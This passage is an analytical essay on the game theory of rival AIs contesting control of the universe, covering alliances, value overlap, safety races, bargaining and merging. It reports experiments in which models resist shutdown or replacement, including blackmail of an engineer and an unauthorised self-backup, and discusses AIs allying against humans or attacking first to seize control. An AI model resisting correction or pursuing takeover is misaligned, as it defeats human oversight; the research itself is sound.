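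Unlike the players in the majority game, A, B and C are not interchangeable. Suppose any two of them could defeat the third and divide its computers equally.

| Alliance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| A and B against C | 55% | 35% | 0% |
| A and C against B | 65% | 0% | 25% |
| B and C against A | 0% | 55% | 35% |

An alliance against C yields the least, because C has the least to take. B and C are each other's best partners, so A, the leader, has the most to fear. But B and C together have only 40 units of effort to A's 50, which might not be enough. If it isn't, A and C would each do best by joining forces against B. A and B might still attack C together if C were a much easier target than either of them.

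An equal division would not make the alliance stable either. If B and C ally against A, A can offer C all of B's computers to change sides. C would then have 40% instead of 35%, and A would keep its 50%. B could respond by offering C 45%. This bidding can continue indefinitely, because the two winners of any alliance hold 90% between them, so at least one has 45% or less. The excluded AI can offer that winner a larger share and still keep something for itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side can calculate what it will get by playing well, but here the result depends on which alliance forms and whether it lasts.

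Promises also become useful, at least for a while, because A and B both benefit from a binding agreement to divide C's computers. Once C is gone, they are rivals again, and A has 55 units of effort against B's 35. So B would be wise to insist on receiving its share of the computers before the attack on C is over.

### Reducing the chance that nobody wins

As with two AIs, all three can gain if they make the disaster less likely. In the contest model, A would break even if it gave up 10 of its 50 units of effort to remove the risk entirely, because 40 of the remaining 80 units is still half. B would break even at about 4.3 of its 30 units and C at about 1.1 of its 10. So if removing the risk took 8 units, A would do it alone, and B and C would benefit without contributing.

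If removing the disaster took 18 units of effort, none of the AIs would do it alone. But if each gave up a fifth of its effort, they would have 40, 24 and 8 units left, and their chances would rise to 55.6%, 33.3% and 11.1%. These are the same chances they would have if removing the disaster took no effort, because without the disaster only relative effort matters, and equal percentage cuts do not change it. Each AI would do even better if the other two did its share, so they would need a way to ensure that all three contribute.

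## How much an AI minds a rival's victory

With three candidates for control, whether the thumbtack AI (B) gains when the paperclip AI (A) becomes more likely to win depends partly on v(A), the value B places on A's control. v(A) measures B's value overlap with A on a scale where control by B is worth 1 and control by nobody is worth 0. It can vary widely even when the two AIs compete for the same computers.

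### Shared goals, partial overlap, indifference and opposition

| Relation | Value overlap | Example of a rival to the paperclip AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | 1 | Another AI that makes the same paperclips |
| Partial overlap | Between 0 and 1 | An AI that makes plastic paperclips, if each is worth 0.4 of a metal one |
| Indifference | 0 | The thumbtack AI |
| Direct opposition | Below 0 | An AI that wants as few paperclips as possible |

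The overlap can also exceed 1, if a rival with the same goal would be better at achieving it.

If one or the other of two candidates is certain to win, an AI that values its own control at 1 and its rival's at v (the overlap) gains d × (1 − v) when its chance of winning rises by d. An indifferent AI (v = 0) gains d. An AI with an overlap of 0.9 gains a tenth of that, so it would give up much less for the same improvement. An AI with an overlap of −1 gains 2d.

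The overlap also determines how much danger an AI would accept to win. Suppose its rival is about to gain control, and the AI can stop it only with an attack that wins control with probability 1 − r and leaves nobody in control with probability r. The attack is worth 1 − r to the AI and the rival's victory is worth v, so the AI attacks if r is less than 1 − v. With an overlap of 0.9, it accepts a risk of up to 10%. An indifferent AI accepts any risk short of certain disaster, and a directly opposed AI would prefer certain disaster to its rival's victory.

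Two AIs need not value each other's control equally. An AI that wants as much metal stationery as possible might value the thumbtack AI's control almost as highly as its own. But if the stationery AI took control and chose to make only staples, the thumbtack AI would get nothing.

Shared goals remove most of the difficulty. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a group with a common goal cannot have a collective action problem in the strict sense, because what benefits each member also benefits the group. Its members could still fail to share information or supervise joint work properly.

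### Why unrelated goals usually mean indifference

The paperclip AI values only paperclips. To oppose the thumbtack AI's goal, it would have to count thumbtacks as bad, and wanting paperclips doesn't imply that. Two goals are opposed only if they concern the same thing and call for opposite outcomes. That would be a coincidence if the AIs' designers chose the goals independently, but less of one if the designers were enemies, since each might build an AI to frustrate the other's plans.

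AIs that are indifferent to each other's goals can still compete fiercely for resources. If A wants to make paperclips and B wants to make thumbtacks, both need metal and energy. But suppose B could fill a galaxy that A can never reach with thumbtacks. A would not give up a single paperclip to prevent this, though it would if it were opposed to thumbtacks rather than indifferent to them.

B's victory could still hurt A slightly if B melted down the 10⁹ paperclips A has already made. But if control is worth 10³⁰ paperclips to A, this lowers the overlap only to about −10⁻²¹, which is negligible for almost any purpose.

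The difference between indifference and opposition to a rival's victory matters for the zero-sum claim once there is some chance that nobody wins. Let a be the value A places on B's control, and b the value B places on A's control. As before, multiply B's utilities by a positive number k and add them to A's.

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains control | 1 | b | 1 + kb |
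| B gains control | a | 1 | a + k |
| Nobody gains control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum only if all three totals are equal, which requires a = −k and b = −1/k. Both overlaps must therefore be negative, and their product must be 1. Two AIs meet this condition if each considers its rival's control exactly as bad as its own control is good, but indifferent AIs never do.

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible also meet the condition, because their utilities are negatives of each other. If there would be 10³⁰ paperclips if the first AI won, 10⁹ if nobody won and none if the second AI won, the overlap would be about −10⁻²¹ for the first AI and −10²¹ for the second. The second AI would therefore care far more about keeping the first from gaining control than about gaining control itself.

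### When an AI values its own survival

If A cares only about paperclips, it should not mind losing to a perfect copy of itself, which has the same goal. If the copy's chance of control comes entirely out of A's 50%, as in the earlier example, A's expected utility is still 0.5, because either winner would make the same number of paperclips.

Now suppose A also wants its own process to keep running, and gives this a weight of 0.3 and paperclips a weight of 0.7. If the copy wins and deletes A, A gets the paperclips but not its survival, so its value overlap with the copy is 0.7. The copy's arrival lowers A's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.425. The copy gives its own survival a weight of 0.3. The two programs are identical, but "my process" refers to a different process in each. If each cared only about its own survival, their overlap would be 0, the same as between A and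 the thumbtack AI.

This rivalry disappears if the winner can be trusted to leave the loser running. It also disappears if A wants to survive only so that paperclips get made, because the copy would make them just as well.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available language models on short dialogues explaining what "I" refers to when the model uses it. In one version, "I" meant the model's objective, so any other system pursuing that objective was the same individual. In another, it meant one running process and its current context. The dialogues contained no preferences or value judgments. They then asked each model to approve or reject a plan to shut it down, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute.

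| What "I" means to the model | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Its objective | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% |
| No such training | 47% | 58% |

The models that identified with their running process nearly always rejected even an identical substitute, as one would expect of an AI that values its own survival. But Hao and Ho had told them in training that they would end when that process did. The experiment shows that a model's beliefs about what it is can carry over to the choices it says it would make, but it doesn't establish that AIs develop such beliefs by themselves. The scenarios were also hypothetical, with a fixed list of answers, and each version was trained only once.

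### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. The paper examines how much the outcome depends on the teams' attitudes to a rival's victory.

- There are n teams. Each has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
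- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets a utility of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI.

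The number e is the teams' enmity. Since a disaster is worth 0 and a team's own success is worth 1, value overlap is 1 − e. An enmity of 0 means the teams share goals, an enmity of 1 means a team is indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster, and anything in between means partial overlap. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams with an enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but leave such teams out of the model.

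They then found the equilibrium levels of safety under three assumptions about what the teams know.

**No information.** If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, all of them choose the same safety s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own working AI to a rival's by e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

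s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1.

**Private information.** If each team knows only its own capability x, then

s = x / (en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. The weaker a team is, the more safety it sacrifices.

**Public information.** If everyone knows every capability, the strongest team wins, but it must be fast enough to discourage the runner-up. Let Δ be its lead in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its victory would then be worth s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore choose

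s = Δ / e

without provoking a challenge, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. Let k = en − e + 1.

- With no information, the risk is 1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and 0 otherwise.
- With private information, it is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ is less than k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.
- With public information, it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e. Otherwise one adds (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) to this.

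The next table uses these formulas with μ = 1, which makes giving up all precautions worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

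Less enmity makes a disaster less likely in every column. But two teams with private information still face a 39% risk of disaster when their enmity is only 0.1. Their scores end up so close that cutting safety slightly can be enough to overtake a rival, so even a weak preference for winning has a large effect.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, so that capability matters much more than cutting corners, the risk with private information is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

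The risk is lowest when teams know nothing. Whether private or public information is worse depends on the other parameters. With μ = 5, an enmity of 1 and two teams, the risk is 5% with private information and 19% with public information. Public information is riskier in this case because it is dangerous whenever the best two teams are close, which happens more often than every team being weak, the only case in which private information is dangerous.

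The no-information formula can also be extended to opposed teams. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 2, each team values its rival's success at −1. Both choose a safety level of 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75%, compared with 50% if they were indifferent to each other's success. Each team's expected utility is then 0, the same as if disaster were certain.

The race in this model always goes to the team with the highest score. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

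e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 50. More decisive races were usually more dangerous. Public information turned out to be safer than private information unless the race was highly decisive, because states that discover a large gap between them compete less. When neither state knew its capability, more enmity still meant less safety. The warning about shared information therefore depends on how decisive a small lead is, while the warning about enmity does not rest on the assumption that the highest score always wins.

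Enmity can also change how a gap between competitors affects the risk, because a hostile competitor that is far behind has little to lose by gambling. In the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead always makes the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports that an only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues, describing earlier work by Stafford and others, say that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

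### Would AIs with unrelated goals fight or ally first?

Writers on AI disagree about what several misaligned superintelligences would do alongside humans. Some expect them to fight almost from the start, because each threatens everything the others want. Even successive versions of one AI might fight for the same reason, if an update changed its goal from making red paperclips to making blue ones.

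On this view, time pressure would make matters worse. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of overpowering humanity today and would have a 1.5% chance next year, but by then an equally strong rival will exist. Waiting would cut its chance of control to 0.75%, so it should attack now, even though it will almost certainly fail. An AI that improves quickly relative to how often rivals appear could wait without lowering its chance of control.

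Others expect the AIs to join forces first, against humans and any AI that sides with humans. They point out that colonial powers and oligarchs have often exploited weaker people together while remaining enemies. The powerful could negotiate faster and in more detail with each other than with their victims, so any offer from the weaker side met a better counter-offer. Superintelligences would have a similar advantage over humans, and might be able to inspect each other's programs or jointly build a successor that serves both their goals.

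Both sides of this dispute mostly assume indifferent AIs, which share an interest in not being shut down. Suppose each of two AIs can either wait and prepare a joint takeover or try to attack the other first. Each AI's payoff is its chance of gaining control. The remaining probability is that humans shut both down, which each AI values at 0.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.55 |
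| A attacks | 0.55, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If the AIs are indifferent to each other's goals and cannot make binding promises, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and both will attack. They fight because striking first gives an advantage, not because their goals are opposed.

A modest overlap in values would make waiting better than attacking. If each AI values the other's control at v, then A, facing a rival that waits, gets 0.5 + 0.5v by waiting and 0.55 + 0.1v by attacking, so waiting is better if v exceeds 0.125. Above about 0.29, waiting is better even against a rival that attacks. This weakens the argument about updated versions, because a slightly different goal doesn't necessarily make a rival an enemy. A red-paperclip AI might well value blue paperclips at more than 0.29 of red ones.

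With no overlap, an alliance depends on whether the AIs can trust each other. Assadi doubts this would be as easy as some writers suppose. If the AIs resemble today's machine learning systems on a much larger scale, their code might be little more transparent to them than human brains are to us. The historical examples are also mixed, because rival colonial powers repeatedly fought each other too, often with local allies. An alliance seems plausible while humans could still shut the AIs down, but it would be most fragile just as that danger passed.

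### Tests in which a new model replaces an old one

An AI that cared only about its goals would welcome a more capable successor with the same goals and resist one with different goals. Developers can test current language models for this pattern by telling them they will be replaced.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind for the system card, or safety report, that it published with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the card, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic gave the model access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement.

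| What the emails implied about the successor | How often the model attempted blackmail |
|---|---|
| It shared the model's values and was more capable | 84% of runs |
| It did not share the model's values | "A higher rate", with no figure in the quoted passage |

The difference in values added at most 16 percentage points to the blackmail rate, since no rate can exceed 100%. The model usually resisted even the successor that a purely goal-driven AI should have welcomed, which resembles rivalry over survival. But it may not have believed the emails, and the setup encouraged a dramatic response. Fortune (2025) reported that the model's only real options were to accept its replacement or attempt blackmail. Anthropic said the model generally preferred ethical ways to preserve itself when it had them. Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic later tested 16 models and concluded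 that the problem was not unique to its own models.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the model found evidence that its developers would replace it with a system built entirely for military use by the Wagner militia. Anthropic got the model to make an unauthorised backup of itself, but described the scenario as barely plausible and saw no sign of more broadly misaligned values. It also warned that models may act differently when they realise a scenario is fictional. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4 said it was in a fictional story designed to make it believe it was in danger of being replaced. An automated search found possible examples of such remarks in only 5 of 414 transcripts, though a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

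These results are very weak evidence about superintelligences. A superintelligence competing for control might have had entirely different training and would be far better at recognising a test. It would also have many more options than blackmail, including pretending to accept its replacement.

Results vary widely even among current models. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes asking a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, about a future in which a successor replaces it and one in which it ends completely, with no successor. The model expressed similar calm about both. The blackmail test might lead one to expect the opposite, but describing feelings is very different from being able to act on them.

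Hao and Ho also gave models a scenario in which they had developed a more capable successor on an operator's instructions and could decide how to configure it. Untrained models configured it to follow the operator in 96% of cases. Models that identified with their objective did so in 46% of cases, made the successor a continuation of themselves in 44%, and made it put their own instructions ahead of the operator's in 10%. When Hao and Ho asked untrained models to fix a successor's preferences permanently, with no backup of the old model, 98% of the answers gave the successor the model's own preferences.

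## Dividing the universe instead of gambling on it

The contests for control considered so far end with one winner or none. But the paperclip AI (A) and the thumbtack AI (B) could agree to split the universe, guaranteeing each a share. If A has a 60% chance of gaining control and B has 40%, the obvious split gives A 60% of the universe and B 40%. Whether the AIs prefer this to the gamble depends on how much each values additional resources when it already has some.

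### Linear, concave and convex utility

Let u(x) be an AI's utility from a share x of the universe's resources, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If the AI has a probability p of winning everything in a contest and otherwise gets nothing, its expected utility from the contest is p. A guaranteed share of size p gives it utility u(p), which could be higher or lower than p.

- Utility is linear if each additional galaxy is worth as much as the last, as in u(x) = x. Then u(p) equals p.
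- It is concave if each additional galaxy is worth less than the last, as in u(x) = √x. Then u(p) is greater than p.
- It is convex if each additional galaxy is worth more than the last, as in u(x) = x². Then u(p) is less than p.

| Utility | A: 60% chance of everything | A: certain 60% | B: 40% chance of everything | B: certain 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| √x | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
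| x² | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

With linear utility, both AIs are indifferent between the split and the gamble. With square-root utility both prefer the split, and with squared utility both prefer the gamble. Economists call these agents risk-neutral, risk-averse and risk-seeking, respectively.

The game is still zero-sum if each AI's utility is linear in the share of the universe it gets. If A gets a share x, its utility is x and B's is 1 − x, so the total is 1, just as it is when one of them wins everything. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), an essay on bargaining between groups with different values, Brian Tomasik concedes that risk-neutral rivals with mutually exclusive goals gain nothing from compromise itself.

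The smallest share of the universe each AI would accept instead of the contest depends on its utility function. If each AI's utility is linear in its share, A needs 60% and B needs 40%, so only one split is acceptable to both. If utility is the square root of its share, A needs 36% and B needs 16%, which leaves 48% to bargain over. If utility is the square of its share, A needs 77% and B needs 63%, so no split is acceptable to both.

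The two AIs can reach a deal even if their utility functions differ. If A's utility is linear in its share and B's is the square root of its share, their minimum acceptable shares add up to 0.76, so a deal is possible. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which benefits both sides because the customer dislikes risk and the insurer hardly minds it. Even if A's utility were the square of its share, the two could reach a deal, because their minimum shares would be 0.77 and 0.16, which add up to less than 1.

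### Which kind of utility would an AI have?

An AI has linear utility if it wants as many paperclips as possible and can make the same number from each ton of metal. Many other goals are easier to satisfy. Tomasik mentions people who want one immortal copy of themselves, with perhaps five or ten backups, and people who want the human race to survive. Both groups could get nearly everything they want from a tiny part of the universe. His example of an agent with convex utility is one that values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half of the universe's matter would produce only a quarter of the value, so this agent would prefer an even chance of getting all of it. He thinks such agents are rare.

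In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon considered a family of goals in which an AI wants copies of a certain genome, up to a maximum of n.

- If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach it, and the AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of everything.
- If n is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the AI prefers the 10% chance.
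- If n is vastly larger, the AI might care mostly about a remote possibility, such as a 10⁻²⁰ chance that unknown physics would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies. It would then want resources mainly for physics experiments, and twice the resources would probably not make a discovery twice as likely.

If this argument is right, even many very ambitious AIs would have diminishing returns from additional resources. The third case is the most speculative, because a decisive experiment might need most of the universe's energy, and then a half share would be nearly useless. We also can't learn from a survey of possible goals which ones AI training will produce.

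Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured how language models treat risk by offering them a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a guaranteed number of tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the two when the guaranteed number was 7.57, and GPT-5.6 when it was 9.49, which they count as risk-neutral. Many recent models seemed to calculate the average payoffs and pick the option with the larger one, whatever the prize was. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 was even more so and often refused to choose.

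Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model might take the certain tokens because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for more tokens, and that they did not separate the two. This matters less here, since either motive would favour splitting the universe. The larger problem is that a model's answers about game tokens may not predict what it would do with real power, let alone what a superintelligence would do.

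Developers might also try to choose the shape of an AI's utility themselves. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources so that humans could afford to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. But suppose its utility were

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

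where w is its wealth in dollars. This function never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. If it thought rebellion had a 50% chance of success and humans had a 51% chance of keeping their word, an offer of $394 would be enough.

With the same function, A and B could easily agree on a split. If both started with nothing, A would give up its 60% chance of everything for a guaranteed $92, and B would give up its 40% chance for $51. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, these sums would be about $920,000 and $510,000, still a negligible part of the universe.

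Forethought argues that a reflective AI would have no particular reason to talk itself out of preferring $92 to a 60% chance of the universe, even though the choice looks foolish, because these preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and nobody could exploit them through a series of bad trades. A more serious doubt is whether training on small sums would affect decisions about enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes a test of this with a small model, Qwen3-8B. According to Forethought, early experiments suggest that risk aversion carries over to astronomical stakes substantially but imperfectly, though those stakes were hypothetical.

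Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always given that description. They then used new question formats, such as open-ended budgets, to compare these models with others trained on the original test's question format. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the others. For the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted. Training can therefore change how models answer such questions, but not yet very precisely.

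### Gains that don't need diminishing returns

Even risk-neutral rivals can gain from a split if they need different things. Tomasik imagines one AI that needs planets for the iron and carbon in its paperclips, and another that needs stars to power simulations of happy minds. Suppose that B's thumbtack factories also use enormous amounts of energy, and that B and its rival value the universe's planets and stars as follows.

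| | Value of all planets | Value of all stars |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If A takes 60% of everything and B takes 40%, they get 0.6 and 0.4, the same as they would expect from the gamble. If A takes all the planets and B takes all the stars, each gets 0.8. Both do much better than in the gamble, even though both have linear utility and neither has any use for the other's product. This is possible because a unit of resources can be worth more to one AI than to the other.

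In Tomasik's main example, two human groups race to control the first artificial general intelligence (an AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking). Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if this means eliminating most habitats. Each group has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the contest has an expected value of 50 for each.

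The welfarists then offer a compromise. They would remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some examples of every species, and add lifelike robots and simulated animals that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists care more about the diversity of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of organisms. The compromise would then guarantee each side a value of about 60, instead of the expected 50 it would get without a deal.

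Tomasik chose these numbers, and they depend on what the ecologists want. If the ecologists valued nature only when humans left it alone, a managed wilderness with robot animals would be worth almost nothing to them. He acknowledges that people often refuse compensation for giving up something they hold sacred, though they may be more willing if the other side makes a concession on something it holds sacred. An AI might have similarly rigid goals. Still, the example shows that two groups can want incompatible futures without ranking every possible future in opposite orders.

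A single object can sometimes serve both goals. Tomasik supposes that a paperclip AI is twice as likely to win as a staple AI, so a simple split would give them 2/3 and 1/3 of the universe. The staple AI then discovers a design for staples with room for paperclips inside. It wouldn't add the paperclips if it won outright, because it doesn't value them, but it could offer to add them in return for more than a third of the universe.

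Suppose that, under a deal, each unit of resources the staple AI receives also yields half as many paperclips as the paperclip AI could have made with it. Under the simple split, the paperclip AI would get 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.83. Even if its share fell to 1/3, it would do as well as in the contest, since 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 is also 2/3. A wide range of deals would therefore benefit both AIs.

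### Merging into one successor

The rivals could also merge into one AI. In his Slate Star Codex essay *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander imagines that humans build a paperclip AI and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build a thumbtack AI. The two agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting or drawing a border, both replace their own programs with a jointly designed successor, which turns the universe into a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Alexander calls this a values handshake.

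The successor would avoid the damage of a war, and it could use every planet and star for whichever product it suited best, without the two sides negotiating each exchange. It would also deal with any third AI as a single party. But each AI would have to trust that the other had really accepted the new program. Trust is a problem for any split, and it is especially serious here because neither AI would keep a separate force.

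A successor needs an exact goal, and a natural choice is a weighted sum of the two AIs' utilities:

w(A) × U(A) + w(B) × U(B).

The main argument for this form is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. As *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) summarises it, if the parties have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, then any Pareto-efficient policy (one where no alternative would be better for all of them) maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

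The reason can be seen on a graph where each policy is a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. If the successor can choose between policies at random, it can reach any point on the line between two points, so the region of possible results has no dents in its edge. Any Pareto-efficient point therefore has a straight line through it with the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights on A's and B's utilities for which that point has the highest weighted sum.

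These weights are not shares of the resources. Suppose both AIs have linear utility, all resources are interchangeable, and the successor gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. Each unit of resources then adds 0.6 to the successor's total utility if it becomes paperclips and 0.4 if it becomes thumbtacks, so the successor makes only paperclips. B gets nothing and would have done better to fight. With equal weights, every split is equally good, so the weights alone don't determine which split the successor chooses. Critch (2017) notes more generally, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, that where the edge of the region is straight, the weights select a whole stretch of it rather than a single point.

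Diminishing returns make the result less extreme. With square-root utility, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A 69% of the universe and B 31%. In the example with planets and stars, any weight for A between 0.2 and 0.8 gives A all the planets and B all the stars. Two AIs that wanted Alexander's 60–40 mix would therefore have to work out which goal produces it, or specify the mix directly.

### When the AIs expect different things

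Harsanyi's theorem requires shared beliefs. Critch and Russell show that if the parties disagree about what will happen, fixed weights can leave both worse off than they need to be.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before they see the cake, both therefore prefer this policy to an even split, which would give each of them 20. No robot with fixed weights can give them both an expected utility of 27.

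Instead, the weights have to change as the robot learns more. At each stage it multiplies each person's original weight by the probability that the person had assigned to what the robot has observed:

new w(A) : new w(B) = w(A) × P(A, observation) : w(B) × P(B, observation),

where P(A, observation) is the probability according to A. If Alice and Bob begin with equal weights and the cake turns out red, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Alice's utility now counts nine times as much as Bob's, so giving her everything scores 9 × 30 = 270, while an equal division scores 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200. Critch describes the process as settling a bet. As long as there is another bet that both parties would accept and the policy could settle, the policy isn't yet Pareto efficient.

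Even two AIs with linear utility and unrelated goals can both expect to gain from a deal if they disagree about probabilities. Suppose A is 90% sure that a distant galaxy contains mostly rocky planets and B is 90% sure that it does not. They could agree that A will get the whole universe if it is right and B will get it otherwise. Each then expects 0.9 of the universe, which is more than the 0.6 and 0.4 they expect from the contest. The proof that two rivals' interests are completely opposed doesn't apply here because it assumed that they agreed about the probabilities.

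The gain is odd because the two expectations add up to 1.8 universes and only one exists. One of the AIs will get nothing and will then regret agreeing. The gain also depends on the AIs still disagreeing after each learns what the other believes. Critch assumes that they do, but notes that if B had seen evidence that A hadn't, A should treat B's confidence as information, and might even give up some weight in return for seeing that evidence. Tomasik expects very rational agents to resolve most factual disagreements, since each should treat the other's opinion as evidence. If A and B resolved theirs, they would have nothing left to bet on, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would be correct.

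### The disagreement point

None of this determines how much each AI gets. As Critch observes, a policy that serves only one party is also Pareto efficient, since any change would make that party worse off. Predicting which efficient deal the AIs will reach requires knowing what each can expect if they don't agree. Game theorists call this pair of values the disagreement point, and for A and B it depends on their chances of gaining control.

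John Nash proposed that two bargainers will choose the deal that maximises

(U(A) − d(A)) × (U(B) − d(B)),

where d(A) and d(B) are the values at the disagreement point. Each bracket is what one side gains from the agreement. If both AIs have linear utility and A's share is x, the product is largest when

x = (1 + d(A) − d(B)) / 2.

If the contest wastes nothing, the disagreement values are d(A) = p and d(B) = 1 − p, so A's share of the universe, x, equals p, its chance of winning all of it. Neither AI then gains anything by agreeing. If the contest would destroy a tenth of the universe's value, both disagreement values fall by a tenth, and both AIs gain by agreeing.

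| A's chance of control | A's share if the contest wastes nothing | A's share if the contest wastes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 59% |
| 70% | 70% | 68% |

If A's chance of winning a fight rises from 60% to 70%, A gets another nine or ten per cent of the universe at B's expense when they divide it, even though they never fight. Both AIs have a reason to agree to a split, but until they do, each has nearly as strong a reason to increase its own chance of winning as it would if they were going to fight.

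Diminishing returns don't remove this conflict. With square-root utility and a contest that wastes no resources, Nash's rule gives A about 61% of the universe when its chance of control is 60%, and about 72% when its chance is 70%. Both AIs strongly prefer a deal to the gamble, but they disagree about the terms at least as much as AIs with linear utility do.

Tomasik applied Nash's rule to the ecologists and the welfarists, using a curve on which the ecologists' utility is 100 − (the welfarists' utility)² / 100.

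| Chance of winning: ecologists, welfarists | Value of the contest | Value of the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50, 50 | 63, 61 |
| 80%, 20% | 80, 20 | 89, 33 |

Both groups benefit from the bargain in each row, but the welfarists get much less from it when they are less likely to win. Tomasik concludes that compromise unavoidably gives more to those with more power. He adds that the relevant measure of power is a group's chance of eventually winning, which may differ from its present strength. A small movement that expects to grow should be wary of settling early, just as the founders of a promising company might refuse an offer to buy it.

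The same curve would result if the ecologists had linear utility in resources and the welfarists had square-root utility. In that case, the bargain at equal odds gives the welfarists only 37% of the resources. They fear losing everything more than the ecologists do, so they accept a smaller share to avoid it. An AI that is easy to satisfy is therefore easy to strike a deal with, but it tends to get worse terms.

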